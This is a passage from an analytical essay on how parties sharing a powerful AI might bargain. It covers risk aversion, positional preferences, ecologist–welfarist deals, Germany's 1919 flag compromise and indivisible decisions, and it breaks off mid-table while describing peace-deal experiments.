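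*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable attitudes to risk that differ between models. But some models are much more stable than others. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, switching between showing the options together and showing them separately changed Claude Opus 5's valuation by almost 1.5 tokens but didn't change those of three other leading models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the choices of one small model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, fitted neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people's choices depart from expected utility. If no utility function describes a model, it makes little sense to ask whether its utility is concave, and the proof for dividing a stock doesn't apply to it.

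Training can bring models' choices closer to the formula. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α = 0.01, and trained each model to answer as it would if its instructions contained such a description. The training used open-ended situations, not menus of gambles with stated probabilities. One test item offers an AI with $70,000 a choice between a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. If the chosen gamble fails, the AI loses the whole $70,000. The formula favours the $28,000 gamble because it is less likely to end in ruin.

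On the standard test menus, the trained models did about as well as models trained directly on such menus. In other formats, such as a choice hidden inside a larger task, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well as the new method. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

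These results show that developers can shift a model's stated choices, at least in models much less capable than the current best. They aren't an independent check on the proposal, because Elliott Thornley, who wrote it with William MacAskill, also worked on this research.

### How cautious people are when the stakes are large

Forethought notes that CARA describes people badly, because it implies that someone with $1 million would refuse exactly the same bets as someone with $1. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025), a laboratory study, cites older research in which people often show decreasing absolute risk aversion and constant relative risk aversion. People with these preferences worry less about a $1,000 gamble as they get richer, but feel much the same about gambling a tenth of their wealth however rich they are.

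The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how cautious a person is. It is 0 for someone who is risk-neutral, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Small differences in this coefficient matter a lot when the prize is large. For example, someone might have $100,000 and a 50% chance of winning another $10 billion.

| Coefficient | Sure gain worth as much as the gamble |
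| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about $2.5 billion |
| 1 | about $31.5 million |
| 2 | about $100,000 |

All three people are risk-averse, so all three would accept half the prize in place of the gamble. But the first would need at least a quarter of it, while the third would settle for almost nothing. If the coefficient is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and increasing the prize hardly raises the smallest certain amount the person would accept. A coefficient of 2 would make people nearly as easy to satisfy as the AI that Forethought wants to build.

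The prizes in laboratory gambles are far too small to show which row applies to control of a powerful AI. In an experiment that Mikaelson and colleagues cite, people tended to become more cautious as real payoffs grew, even relative to the size of the stakes. If that pattern continued far beyond the amounts in the experiment, it would make compromise more attractive.

The people who negotiate over a shared AI may also be deciding for others, and people are often, though not always, more cautious with other people's money. Pay can change this, as when hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own wealth take more risks with the fund's. A state or company could do the same with its negotiators, whose willingness to compromise would then depend partly on how they are paid.

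Caution about income may be weak evidence of caution about moral aims. Another dollar matters less to a rich person because people make their most urgent purchases first. This reason doesn't apply to saving lives, since the millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Someone could still be risk-averse about the number of lives saved, but Forethought's example of an AI that turns on humanity suggests that strong risk aversion about welfare has consequences few people would accept. Experiments by Dhoot and colleagues offer a faint parallel. In the Gemma models, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved.

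### Why caution may fade with abundance

If Forethought's earlier essay is right that the very rich soon run out of self-interested wants, a risk-aversion coefficient measured on ordinary incomes would poorly predict how people would bargain over galaxies.

Suppose, for example, that each of two parties has personal wants worth up to 100 units of utility, and the first few units of resources satisfy nearly all of them. Each party also has a cause, such as spreading its way of life, that adds 1 unit of utility for every unit of resources, without limit. A party with x units of resources then has utility 100 × (1 − e^(−x)) + x. If the parties don't reach a deal, a fair coin toss decides which of them gets all the resources.

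| Size of the stock | Smallest share each party would accept | Share left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.8% | 84% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.995% | 0.01% |

As the stock grows, the parties at first become easier to satisfy, because the coin toss still puts all their personal wants at risk. Once the stock is large enough, almost everything at stake goes to the cause, so each party insists on nearly half.

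The benefit of compromise levels off as the stakes grow. With 1,000 units, an even split is worth 600 to each party and the coin toss is worth 550. With a million units, they are worth 500,100 and 500,050. The gain is 50 in both cases, and all of it comes from protecting the loser's personal wants. The parties could get about 99% of that gain by guaranteeing each other 5 units and tossing a coin for the rest. At very large stakes, this kind of risk aversion therefore supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone much more strongly than an even division of everything. Parties with different causes could still gain by trading, since gains from trade don't depend on risk aversion.

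Forethought has its own doubts about how people would use great wealth. Today's billionaires have more than enough for their personal needs, yet most give away only a modest part of their fortunes. Perhaps self-interested wants take much more wealth to satisfy than the argument assumes, in which case people would stay cautious at higher levels of wealth. But modest giving is weak evidence of that, because the want that diminishes most slowly as a person gets richer may not be charitable. Someone who always wants a bigger company or more land has as little reason as a devoted altruist to accept a small guaranteed share.

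## Deep ecologists and animal welfarists: when each side cares what the other does

So far, each party has cared mainly about its own share. In many disputes over values, each side also objects to what the other would do with its share, as in Tomasik's main example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Each values its own victory at 100 and the other side's at 0, so each expects a value of 50 from the race.

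The welfarists could offer a deal in which they remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Ecologists who care more about rare species and majestic animals than about the number of termites might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain, compared with an expected 50 from the race.

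Tomasik chose these numbers without data on what real ecologists would accept, but they require only modest assumptions. The welfarists get 60 if they simply count suffering animals. The ecologists get 60 if the most valued 40% of animals, together with the robots and simulations, provide 60% of what they want. Some ecologists would reject the substitutes, though. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who liked knowing that predators lived in his woods even if he never saw them, and would have been less satisfied with robots. Tomasik also suspects that robot animals would suffer to some degree.

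For illustration, he draws the frontier as E = 100 − W²/100, where E is the ecologists' utility and W the welfarists'. If both sides get the same utility, each gets about 62. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, Nash's rule gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from the race. The animals take no part in the bargaining, so their suffering counts only as much as the welfarists' power allows.

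Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he wouldn't settle early for a small concession. But waiting is also a gamble, which he compares to a start-up turning down a buyer, as Groupon did when Google offered $5.75 billion in 2010. By 2012, Groupon's market value was below that offer.

### Dividing the land

A simpler compromise would be to partition the land, with the ecologists keeping part of it wild and the welfarists managing the rest. Let e be the share left wild, and suppose the ecologists' utility is √e because they would protect their favourite ecosystems first. A coin toss for all the land gives each side an expected utility of 0.5.

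The welfarists care about what happens on the ecologists' land. If their loss is proportional to e, the share of land left wild, their utility is 1 − e. An even partition then gives them 0.5, no better than the coin toss, while the ecologists get 0.707. Leaving 40% of the land wild is better than the coin toss for both sides, giving the ecologists 0.63 and the welfarists 0.6, close to the numbers Tomasik stipulated.

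Now suppose the first wild areas hurt the welfarists most, so that their utility is 1 − √e. An even partition gives them only 0.293. The ecologists need at least 25% of the land to do as well as in the coin toss, and the welfarists can accept at most 25%, so no value of e is better than the coin toss for both sides. The table compares these two cases with two others.

| Welfarists' utility | Value to them of an even partition | Wild shares that both sides prefer to the coin toss |
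| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − e² (the first wild areas hurt least) | 0.75 | 25% to 71% |
| 1 − e (every wild area hurts equally) | 0.5 | 25% to 50% |
| 1 − e^0.75 (the first areas hurt somewhat more) | 0.41 | 25% to 40% |
| 1 − √e (the first areas hurt much more) | 0.29 | none |

Caring about the other side's share therefore doesn't by itself rule out compromise. The welfarists dislike all four partitions to some extent, but a coin toss could leave them with an entirely wild world. Whether a compromise is better depends on how quickly the harm grows with the size of the reserve. In the third row, the welfarists' utility is no longer concave, but the ecologists' risk aversion still makes a deal possible. In the last row, the two utilities always add up to 1, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Tomasik expects the frontier to bulge outward unless two sets of values are complete opposites,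 as these two are over partitions of uniform land.

Which row applies depends on why the welfarists object. If they count suffering animals, and every acre holds about the same number, their loss is proportional to e. If they mostly can't bear to live in a world with any such wilderness, the first reserve causes most of their loss. People often have this attitude towards sacred values. Tomasik's welfarists want to reduce total suffering, so they are probably closer to the proportional case.

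Real land isn't uniform, which makes a good partition easier to find. Suppose insect-rich wetlands hold 70% of the suffering but only 30% of what the ecologists value. If the welfarists take the wetlands and leave everything else wild, each side gets 0.7, even if both have linear utilities.

One advantage of an ordinary partition is that the parties can ignore each other. But here the welfarists would want to check that the reserves weren't growing and that the ecologists were keeping any promises about how to run them. Tomasik thinks this would be hard between distant galaxies, because the inhabitants could destroy the inspectors, possibly without anyone being able to prove it. He suggests that each galaxy should contain a balance of factions, so that the factions can restrain one another.

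When people care what others do, giving each person control of their own affairs can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Sen (1970) made this point in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In the version on Econlib, Mr. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd read it. Mr. Lewd would most like Mr. Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides only what he himself reads, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

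The coin toss can also be better for both men than this division of control. If Prude wins, nobody reads the book, and if Lewd wins, Prude reads it. Prude therefore gets his first or second choice from the toss, rather than the last choice he gets from the division. Lewd gets his first or last choice rather than his second, so he prefers the toss if he values his second choice at less than the midpoint between the other two.

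### One policy for all the land

Tomasik's deal is closer to a hybrid policy than to a partition, because it changes which animals live in the wild, and how, instead of giving each side its own territory. A hybrid can succeed where every partition fails, but it has to provide what one side wants without much of what the other side hates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mixture of protected species, robots and painless simulations gives the ecologists 70% of the value of a complete wilderness with only 10% of the suffering. The most difficult type of welfarists, whose utility falls with the square root of the suffering, would get 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. The ecologists would get 0.7, so both sides would do much better than with the coin toss.

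A second example from Tomasik does this without new technology. A robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that also makes them suffer, and campaigners want a law banning the algorithm. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the most valuable uses, and the campaigners prevent much of the suffering.

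Hybrids also help parties who aren't risk-averse. Tomasik's risk-neutral paperclip-maker and staple-maker, with chances of winning of two thirds and one third, gain nothing from just splitting the resources. He then imagines a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose that resources spent on these staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips alone, without reducing the number of staples. If the staple-maker gets half the resources and uses this design, it gets 0.5 instead of an expected 0.33, and the paperclip-maker gets 0.75 instead of 0.67. Without a deal, the staple-maker would have no reason to use the design, so it can ask for more than a third of the resources in return.

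The parties can also keep separate territories and adjust what they do there. Forethought imagines one person who wants a galaxy of perfectly free people and another who wants a galaxy of blissful people. Each could make changes that cost little by their own standards and matter a lot to the other. Tomasik compares such cases to pollution, where the people affected can pay the polluter to stop. If other factions wanted to run computations that suffer, people who give priority to reducing suffering could offer them stars and planets to use slightly more expensive algorithms that don't. (A known willingness to pay can also attract threats.)

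Sometimes no hybrid is available. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. If each values worship in proportion to its amount, getting half the temples is worth the same to each of them as a coin toss for all the temples.

Without a hybrid, Annie and Bob lose only one source of gain. If the first temples matter more to them than later ones, both still prefer an even split to the coin toss, by the same proof that applies to a stock of resources. Even if each considers the other's worship a sacrilege, this alone doesn't make the split worse than the toss. For example, if each values a world full of their own temples at 1 and a world full of the other's at −1, the even split and the coin toss are both worth 0.

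Annie and Bob could still both gain by building something else. If each values a world full of hospitals at 0.2, both prefer it to the even split and to the coin toss. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar proposal in 2008, which Tomasik quotes. Under it, charities for and against gun control would cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries.

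Tomasik hadn't heard of any organization that does this, and he suggests some reasons. Each side may overestimate how much its own money achieves, and the less effective side may insist on a one-for-one ratio because accepting any other would mean admitting that it is less effective. Opposed groups also don't cancel out exactly. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides many services besides lobbying for abortion rights. And some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on, which a donation to a neutral cause wouldn't do.

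Such deals can also hurt people who aren't part of them. Forethought gives the example of a coalition agreeing to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which Forethought considers worthless and Tomasik's welfarists might consider terrible. Forethought doesn't expect such harms to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That seems plausible for most pairs of values, but it gives little reassurance to welfarists facing a coalition of ecologists.

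### Wanting more than the other side

A positional preference is a preference for having more than others, whatever the absolute amount. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. *Priority and Position*, a philosophical paper on equality, illustrates the difficulty with the opera singer Maria Callas. If Callas holds the top rank, another singer can reach it only if Callas loses it.

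Suppose Alice and Bob each get a utility of 1 from having more than the other and 0 otherwise. An even split gives both of them 0, and a 60/40 split gives 1 to whoever gets 60% and 0 to the other. The coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and no certain division is better for both.

If Alice and Bob value a lead in proportion to its size, each extra percentage point is worth the same to them. Their utilities are then linear again, so they are indifferent between an even split and the coin toss. The even split is much worse than the coin toss only if they value being slightly ahead much more than being level.

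Most people with positional preferences presumably also care about how much they have. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its share, plus a bonus b for being ahead. A coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 + b/2 to each party. An even split is worth 0.707, so both prefer it to the toss only if b is less than about 0.41. But they could instead toss a coin for who gets 51% and who gets 49%. This is worth about 0.707 + b/2 to each, which is better than a coin toss for everything however large b is, because each party has the same chance of being ahead and keeps about half either way.

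If only Alice cares about being ahead, they don't need a lottery. She can take 51% and be certain of her lead. Bob gets 49%, which is worth 0.7 to him, compared with 0.5 from the coin toss. The difficult case is when both insist on leading.

Surveys suggest that many people have some positional preferences, at least about income. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They would earn $50,000 a year in the first while others earned $25,000, and $100,000 in the second while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such findings, quotes their result that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. In their 2005 follow-up survey, health and safety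 were among the least positional.

Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, used the same approach in France and got mostly similar results. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022 to choose between receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 and receiving €4,000 a month while others received €6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference.

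Only 32.8% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. The share who chose the relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only one of six items for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher relative income, which suggests that the question measures concern about status. Behringer and colleagues think the figure for income may be too low, because people who feel short of money choose the larger amount whatever others get.

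If we picked two principals at random from these respondents, both would prefer the positional income in only about 11% of pairs. But the respondents were choosing between hypothetical salaries, and the people and states competing to control a powerful AI may care much more about being ahead than the average German does.

A more basic problem with the survey design is that it offers only two worlds, one in which the respondent is ahead and one in which the respondent is behind. Someone who would most like everyone to have the same might choose to be ahead just to avoid being behind. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated the design with equality as an added option, and most participants preferred equality to status. Celse et al. (2021), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, also found that most participants had egalitarian preferences about health. The German survey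 doesn't resolve this problem, because answering "no preference" is not the same as choosing an equal outcome.

An even split fully protects a party that hates to be behind, but it gives nothing extra to one that wants to be ahead. Suppose a party's utility is the square root of its share, minus 0.3 if it has less than the other side. The even split is still worth 0.707, but the penalty lowers the value of the coin toss from 0.5 to 0.35. A party that cares a lot about the other side's share in this way therefore has more reason to compromise than one that doesn't care at all.

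## The Weimar flag: decisions that cannot be divided or mixed

An agreement can divide land or computing time in any proportion, but a national flag seems impossible to share because a country normally flies only one. Germany had to choose its flag in 1919, after it lost the First World War and its emperor abdicated. An elected National Assembly met in Weimar to write the new republic's constitution. Conservatives wanted to keep the empire's black, white and red. Most supporters of the republic wanted black, red and gold, the colours of the democratic revolution of 1848.

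### The vote of July 1919

*Voting on the Flag of the Weimar Republic* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) describes four proposals for the flag. The radical left wanted plain red. The government, a coalition led by the Social Democrats, proposed black, red and gold. The right-wing parties and some members of the coalition's two centrist parties wanted the imperial colours, black, white and red. Other centrists offered a compromise in which the national colours would be black, red and gold, but merchant ships would fly the imperial colours with black, red and gold in the upper corner.

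The Assembly voted on one proposal at a time, starting with the most extreme, until one won a majority. It rejected red, then rejected the imperial colours by 190 votes to 111, then adopted the compromise by 211 to 90. It therefore never voted on plain black, red and gold. The chronology *July 1919*, from Weimarer Republik e.V., dates the decision to 3 July.

If the 106 Social Democrats who voted for the compromise had voted against it, it would have failed, leaving the black, red and gold flag that their own government had proposed. Sixty-nine members voted for the imperial colours and then against the compromise, even though it was closer to what they wanted than black, red and gold. Gershkov and colleagues suspect that these members wanted to show that they might reject the whole constitution over the flag, and that they could safely vote against the compromise because they expected it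 to pass anyway.

### How long the compromise held

The compromise divided the flags by use, with one for the nation and another for its merchant ships. The two sides soon disagreed about which uses each flag should cover. In 1921 the government issued rules for official flags, five in the republican colours and five in the imperial ones, which set off a lively debate in parliament, as the German parliament's research service recounts in *Vor 100 Jahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). In 1922 nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. Rossol (2025) explains in *Five things we can learn about current English ‘flag wars’ from Germany* that by the mid-1920s the republican flag stood for democracy and the imperial one for its opponents.

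On 5 May 1926, Chancellor Hans Luther and President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree that extended the use of the merchant flag to land. Embassies and consulates outside Europe, and those in European ports that merchant ships visited, had to fly it beside the national flag. TIME's *Nine-Tenths Imperial* reported that the cabinet had first wanted every embassy and consulate to fly both flags, but backed down within the week.

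A week later, parliament rejected a motion of no confidence but passed a motion of censure by 176 votes to 146, according to *Kabinett Luther gestürzt* (1926), a newspaper report from Halle. The censure motion came from the German Democratic Party, one of the centrist parties behind the 1919 compromise. The right-wing nationalists abstained, according to *Kurze Tagesübersicht* (1926), a report in another newspaper. They were the strongest supporters of the imperial colours, yet they did not defend the cabinet that had expanded the use of those colours. The cabinet resigned that evening, but the decree stayed in force.

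The compromise therefore survived in law for more than thirteen years, until the Nazis took power in 1933 and banned the republican colours, but it was much less successful at ending the quarrel. In the summers of 1927 and 1928, according to Rossol, republican holidaymakers often complained that people had stolen or damaged the flags on their sandcastles, and a minister sent extra police to the beaches. The historian Peter Reichel thinks the compromise began a permanent dispute that had only losers. Another historian, Verena Wirtz, sees it as a sign that the republic could live with competing symbols, and blames the crisis of 1926 on an attempt to settle the matter from above. The timing gives Wirtz some support, since the government fell over a change to the rules on where each flag flew, seven years after the Assembly had set them.

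### Where a compromise sits, and when people vote on it

Gershkov and colleagues built a model to explain why the compromise won. It places the left's favourite at −1, the right's at +1 and the compromise in between. Each voter leans left or right, but also gives some weight to everyone else's average leaning, perhaps because they will have to work together later. If voters gave no weight to one another's leanings, each would prefer an extreme, and the compromise would never win.

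Suppose 51 or more of 101 voters lean left, and each gives 40% of the weight to their own leaning. They prefer a compromise at 0 to their own extreme if at least 42 voters lean right. If they instead give 60% of the weight to their own leaning, they never prefer the compromise at 0 while they are in the majority. But they do prefer a compromise at −0.5, halfway between 0 and their own extreme, if at least 32 voters lean right.

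The order of voting matters because members learn from each vote how many opponents they have. In 1919 the Social Democrats saw 111 members vote for the imperial colours before they voted on the compromise. Gershkov and colleagues conclude that this probably changed their votes, although the party would have voted the same way if it had liked the compromise all along. If the Social Democrats did change their minds, and the compromise was at about −0.5, left-leaning members gave their own leaning a weight of at most 0.65.

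If the Assembly had voted first on the extreme with more initial support, that side might have abandoned its favourite for the compromise before learning how few opponents it had. Leaving that extreme until last, as the Assembly did, is safer. An earlier version of the paper, *The Art of Compromising* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2019), compares voting on one option at a time with the procedure in English-speaking parliaments, which set two options against each other and let the winner go on to the next round. Starting with the two extremes shows how much support each side has. In the model, this can always lead to the option that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote if everyone's views were known. Voting on one option at a time sometimes misses that option.

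The person who drafts a compromise may favour their own side rather than seek a fair midpoint. A drafter who wants the right's favourite but fears a left-wing majority may offer the compromise furthest to the right that the left would still accept, to avoid ending up with the left's favourite.

Winning a majority also doesn't mean that a compromise beats a lottery, because votes show only how people rank the options, and the comparison with a lottery depends on how much they like each one. Suppose the compromise is at −0.5, each side's ideal is its own extreme, and the alternative is a lottery that gives the left a 75% chance of getting its flag. The left then expects 0.75 from the lottery and the right expects 0.25.

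| How each side's utility falls with distance from its ideal | Left's utility from the compromise | Right's utility from the compromise | Compared with the lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the square of the distance | 0.94 | 0.44 | Better for both |
| In proportion to the distance | 0.75 | 0.25 | The same |
| With the square root of the distance | 0.50 | 0.13 | Worse for both |

Each side ranks the three options in the same order in every row, so we can't tell from the Assembly's records whether its members would have done better to draw lots.

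### Why the proof fails

The proof for a divisible stock first averages the parties' favourite outcomes, then uses concavity to show that everyone likes the average at least as much as the lottery. But some decisions have no average that can be carried out. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Even if both are risk-averse, no certain outcome gives each of them half, so the proof fails at its first step.

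Many decisions look impossible to divide or mix until someone finds a middle option. German law banned doctors from advertising abortions, and the obvious choices were to keep the ban or repeal it. The German parliament instead let doctors announce that they perform abortions, but not give details of the methods. In other cases, people choose not to use a middle option that is easy to find. Arbitrators often decide disputes about money, which is easy to divide, but Peitler quotes the American Arbitration Association's claim that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases.

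A middle option can also exist but be worse for everyone than the average of the extremes. The parties can then carry out the blend, but their utilities are not concave, so the second step of the proof fails. In 1926 Edwin Redslob, the official in charge of the republic's visual design, proposed a "unity flag" that combined the two sets of colours. It met with ridicule, and he then held a competition, which drew more than a thousand designs but didn't solve the problem either. Rossol explains that "flags are not made for nuance". If each camp valued its own flag at 1, the other's at 0 and the unity flag at 0.3, both would have preferred a coin toss, worth an expected 0.5 to each.

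It was therefore easier to use different flags for different purposes than to combine the two designs in one flag. The merchant flag gave the conservatives a design that was still almost entirely imperial, whereas neither camp could recognize a blend as its own.

Peitler's example shows how bad an equal outcome can be. With illustrative numbers, one option gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.2, another gives Alice 0.2 and Bob 1, and the best option that treats them equally gives each 0.2. A coin toss between the first two gives each an expected 0.6, three times as much as the equal outcome.

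An irreversible decision raises a different problem, because the parties can't take turns. Two parties who can't blend their flags could otherwise fly them in alternate years, and a risk-averse party would prefer that to a single coin toss for permanent control. But if the first year's choice binds every later year, they can't split the years equally, and the first step of the proof fails again. They also can't replace one large draw with many small ones, whose results would tend to even out. The proof still works if the decision has a good middle option, because the parties can adopt that option permanently.

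### Trading across issues

Parties can often avoid these problems by deciding several things together, as Alice and Bob did when one took the computing time and the other took the land. Suppose they now disagree about two yes-or-no decisions, neither of which has a middle option. Alice gives the first a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, while Bob gives them the opposite weights. If each concedes the decision that matters less to them, both get 0.7 for certain, compared with an expected 0.5 from a coin toss for control of both decisions.

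If both parties give the first issue a weight of 0.7, one of them gets 0.7 and the other 0.3. A risk-neutral party would not accept the smaller package in place of a fair coin toss for everything, but a risk-averse party might. For example, if a party's utility is the square root of the weights it wins, the smaller package is worth 0.55 and the coin toss 0.5.

With many small issues, the parties can come close to any division they like. If each party's utilities add up across issues, the parties can match the expected utilities of any lottery over whole packages of decisions while drawing lots for no more issues than there are parties. This follows from a theorem that Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved in the 1960s. Two parties with a thousand issues, for example, need to draw lots for at most two of them.

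They could also skip the last two draws and settle those issues however they like. If no issue is worth more than 0.001 to either party, each ends up at most 0.002 below what the lottery offered. With ten parties, the largest shortfall would be 0.01. The largest shortfall depends on the number of parties and the size of the largest issues, so adding more small issues doesn't increase it.

With two parties, Alice and Bob, the issues are ranked from highest to lowest by their importance to Alice divided by their importance to Bob. Alice takes issues from the top of the list and Bob takes them from the bottom until they meet, which leaves at most one issue in dispute.

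The theorem guarantees only that the parties can nearly match the lottery. To do better, they must have different priorities, as in the two-issue trade, or be risk-averse about how much they win in total. If a thousand issues matter equally to both, risk-averse parties can take 500 each, as they would split a stock in half. An assistant that makes many small decisions for the same people could easily use this method.

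Bundling helps less if one issue outweighs the rest. Suppose a single decision makes up 90% of what both parties care about, and utility is again the square root of the weight won. The party that gives up this decision in return for everything else gets a utility of only 0.32, so it would rather toss a coin for everything, which gives each party an expected utility of 0.5. But both can do better by tossing a coin only for the large decision, which they can't share, and letting the loser decide everything else. This raises each party's expected utility to 0.63.

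### Paying the loser

Money can substitute for a large number of small issues. Suppose the arbitrator's item is worth $60 to Alice and $40 to Bob. If both care only about average winnings, a fair toss is worth $30 to Alice and $20 to Bob. If Alice instead takes the item and pays Bob $25, she gains $35 and he gains $25, so both do better than with the toss. Any payment between $20 and $30 would work. If the item is worth the same to both, a payment of half its value gives each of them the same average as the toss without the risk, so cautious parties would still prefer the payment.

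This makes truly indivisible disputes rarer than they seem, and scholars who study indivisible prizes as a cause of war have to explain why the winner doesn't compensate the loser. Compensation works only if the winner has something the loser wants, the loser is willing to take it, and the loser trusts the winner to deliver it. When the decision is irreversible, it is safer to compensate the loser first, because afterwards the winner has what it wanted and the loser has nothing to withhold. Principals who share an AI can avoid this problem if they agree on both the decision and the compensation in advance and the AI carries them out.

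### When a lottery is the best that is left

If the parties have nothing to trade, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss for the single item. Peitler objects that no rational arbitrator could strictly prefer this, because an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility values the toss at the average of its two possible results, which can't exceed the better one.

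Peitler's own rule scales each person's utility from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for that person's best outcome, and picks the option with the highest total. The two ways of awarding a single item tie at 1, so the arbitrator may still toss a coin to break the tie. The rule differs more from a coin toss when the totals are unequal. Suppose one option gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.4, and the other gives Alice 0.3 and Bob 1. Peitler's rule picks the first every time, because 1.4 is more than 1.3. A coin toss would be worth 0.65 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob, so Bob gets 0.4 instead of 0.7 under the rule because the totals differ by only 0.1.

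Peitler holds that fairness requires the arbitrator to give everyone equal consideration, not necessarily equal chances. He accepts that a public coin toss can have other advantages. People may mind losing less if they had a real chance of winning, and the toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. The second advantage seems especially important for a shared AI. A small error in measuring the principals' utilities could reverse the AI's decision, and the principals would find it hard to check the measurements, but they could all watch a draw.

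### Once-only decisions by a shared AI

Suppose two principals, Alice and Bob, share an AI that could launch self-copying probes to other stars, and nobody could call the probes back. If they disagree about what the probes should do, they can still divide the decision by sending probes to different places, or by putting something for each party in every probe, as in Tomasik's "compromise payload". Compromise is harder if Alice wants a launch now and Bob wants none at all.

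Alice and Bob could still choose a launch date. Suppose Alice values every year after the launch, Bob values every year before it, and each discounts the future at a constant rate. A coin toss between launching now and never launching would be worth 0.5 to each of them. The table shows what a launch in 40 years would be worth to them by comparison.

| Alice's yearly discount rate | Bob's yearly discount rate | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
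| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Delay is a good compromise if Alice, who wants the launch, is more patient than the other party. If they are equally patient, every launch date is as good as some lottery, and no date is better for both. If Alice is less patient, a launch in 40 years is worse for both than the coin toss, much like the unity flag.

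The creation of a new kind of mind may be harder to divide. Suppose Alice wants the AI to create digital minds and Bob objects. If Bob is worried about how much they might suffer, he and Alice can limit the number of minds and set conditions for their treatment, as in the deals over wild animals. But suppose Bob loses 80% of what he cares about as soon as one such mind exists. Any agreed number above zero then leaves him with at most 20%, and zero leaves Alice with nothing, so no agreed number is better for both than a fair coin toss. Deleting the minds later might not undo the decision, since minds that matter morally could have a claim to go on existing. Alice and Bob would have to look for a trade on some other issue before drawing lots.

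A lottery over an irreversible step has its own flaw, because a decision not to take the step can usually be reopened. If Alice loses the toss, she can ask for another one next year. With a fair toss every year, the chance that the AI still hasn't launched the probes or created the minds after five years is only about 3%. To give Bob the even chance he agreed to, the principals would have to make a no as binding as a yes, perhaps by having the AI refuse to reopen the question. They then couldn't change their minds if they learned something new, which is a real drawback when they are deciding whether to do something nobody has done before.

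## Peace deals over sacred values: when half is worth almost nothing

Land is easy to divide, yet some people refuse any division of land they consider sacred. If half of it would be worth almost nothing to them, a lottery for the whole could be better for everyone than a split. But they may only mean that the land is not for sale. Someone who would never sell it could still much prefer half of it to none.

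### Three versions of a peace deal

The best-known experiments on sacred values and peace deals come from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied. If participants rejected any trade-off over an issue in exchange for peace, however great the benefit to their people, Ginges and colleagues counted the issue as a sacred value for them and called them moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about the Land of Israel. About four in five refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their former homes, and 54% of the students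 were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return.

Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only a painful concession, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side to the painful concession alone. Each group had two sets of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

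| Participants | Concession by their own side | Material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
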